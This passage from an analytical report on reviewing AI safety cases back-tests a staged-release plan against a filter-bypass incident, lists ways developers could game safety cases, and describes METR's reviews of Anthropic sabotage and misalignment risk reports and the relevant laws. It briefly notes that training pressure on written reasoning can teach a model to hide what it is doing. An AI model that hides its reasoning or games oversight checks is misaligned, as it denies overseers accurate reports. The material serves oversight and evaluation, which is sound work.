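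Suppose a developer in May 2025 had a plan like the one for the staged release, but measured exposure instead of dollars. At $20 per affected session, the $1 million limit equals 50,000 sessions, so the test uses a limit of 50,000 unfiltered exchanges. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day.

| Part of the plan | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| Limit of 50,000 unfiltered exchanges | The platforms exceed it in about three hours and end up roughly 2,700 times over it. |
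| Margin that allows 43 hours to notice | The failure lasts about 11 months. |
| Trigger based on logged conversations | It never goes off, because the flag stopped the logging. |
| Harmless test request sent daily through the public website | It finds nothing, because the filters work there. |
| The same request sent daily through every route to the model | It finds the gap within a day, after up to 400,000 exchanges. |
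| Software that refuses traffic whenever the filters are off | No unfiltered exchanges take place. |

The plan fails unless it already included the last safeguard. Daily tests on every route would have made the failure much shorter, but they would still have missed the limit. The third row is the most worrying because a count of zero suspicious conversations would have looked reassuring.

The actual harm appears to have been small. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A reviewer should still mark the back-test as a failure, because the plan did nothing to keep the harm small. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from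 very low to low, and said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Passing is only weak evidence that a plan would handle hazards unlike any seen before. The documented incidents are those that somebody noticed, and many were slow enough to investigate. A plan that would have caught an 11-month gap may be useless against a loss that takes 45 minutes. The developer has probably also read about the same incidents and designed its safeguards around them, even if the reviewer deletes the obvious ones. The sample is small too. A plan that passed all ten back-tests could still fail for up to 26% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence, and that figure doesn't apply to dissimilar ones.

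A reviewer can make the test somewhat harder by using incidents that became public after the developer finished the case. Failures are more informative than passes, since one failure can reveal a route to the model that nobody was watching.

### How a developer could game the case

There are no documented examples of anyone gaming these methods in a safety case. But opportunities to do so are easy to find in the staged release, and some existing risk reports have similar problems, whether or not anyone intended them.

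The developer's simplest trick is to narrow the ranges. If the developer drops the highest value for the share of sessions affected and the highest value for the cost, only 12 of the 27 futures remain, and the plan fails in none of them. The reviewer should extend every range until the plan fails, then ask the developer why the values at that point are unrealistic.

A convenient best estimate is harder to spot because it can come from how somebody asked a question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do so would have counted as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic contacted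 the five people who initially gave higher answers to clarify what they meant, but didn't contact those whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

Developers can set a trigger so high that it is almost never reached. In the earlier example of unexplained anomalies, raising the trigger from four a week to ten would lengthen the average wait from about three weeks to about 17 years. They can also change a trigger later. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give attackers significant help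 but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, and Anthropic discloses it near the start of its August report. A safety case that relied on the old threshold would still need a new argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line.

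A developer can also build a simulation too complex for anyone outside to check. The reviewer should ask for the code and try to reproduce the main result with a much simpler formula. If the simulation and the formula disagree, the developer has to identify which added detail causes the difference and provide evidence for that detail. A result that nobody outside the company can reproduce should count as unsupported.

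### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing examples of this kind of work. They show how much depends on access.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the new model.

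In the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR also agreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it and relied on outside evidence, including months of public use. A reviewer who has to decide before a release won't have evidence from public use.

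Anthropic had the right to veto both of those 2026 reviews. It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions to it.

METR had much greater access for its November work, including extensive private data. It agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. Other readers therefore had to take more on trust, even though METR could check more than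 before.

This problem may be smaller for a case built on planning methods. A spending cap, a list of ranges and a record of drill times reveal little about how to train a model, although the drill times might help attackers by showing how long staff take to respond.

Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that missed an incident from January 2026. The company found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR.

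In a similar exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside each company over a single month. Using the same month for all four makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering date.

### What the law requires on unforeseen risks

The European Union comes closest to requiring a search for unlisted hazards. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework. The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list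 other possible systemic risks, decide which ones apply, and include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Info-gap analysis could help justify that margin, and scenario discovery could help with risks outside the four, but signatories would still need a list.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well as public releases. Its definition of catastrophic risk, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, covers "foreseeable" risks from a short list of incident types. A developer therefore has to address those types of incident, but a hazard that nobody could have foreseen falls outside the definition. The staged release's $1 million claim about payments would satisfy neither law, because both cover far larger harms.

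SB 53 may even discourage precise triggers. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to cut traffic within one day.

The US government's 2026 framework is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require developers to provide a hazard list or a safety case. A future federal law might require a list. Anthropic has proposed that developers test their models against four "Enumerated Risk" categories and publish a risk report on them at least every six months. Under that proposal, a developer could use the planning methods as additional evidence but would still have to report on all four categories.
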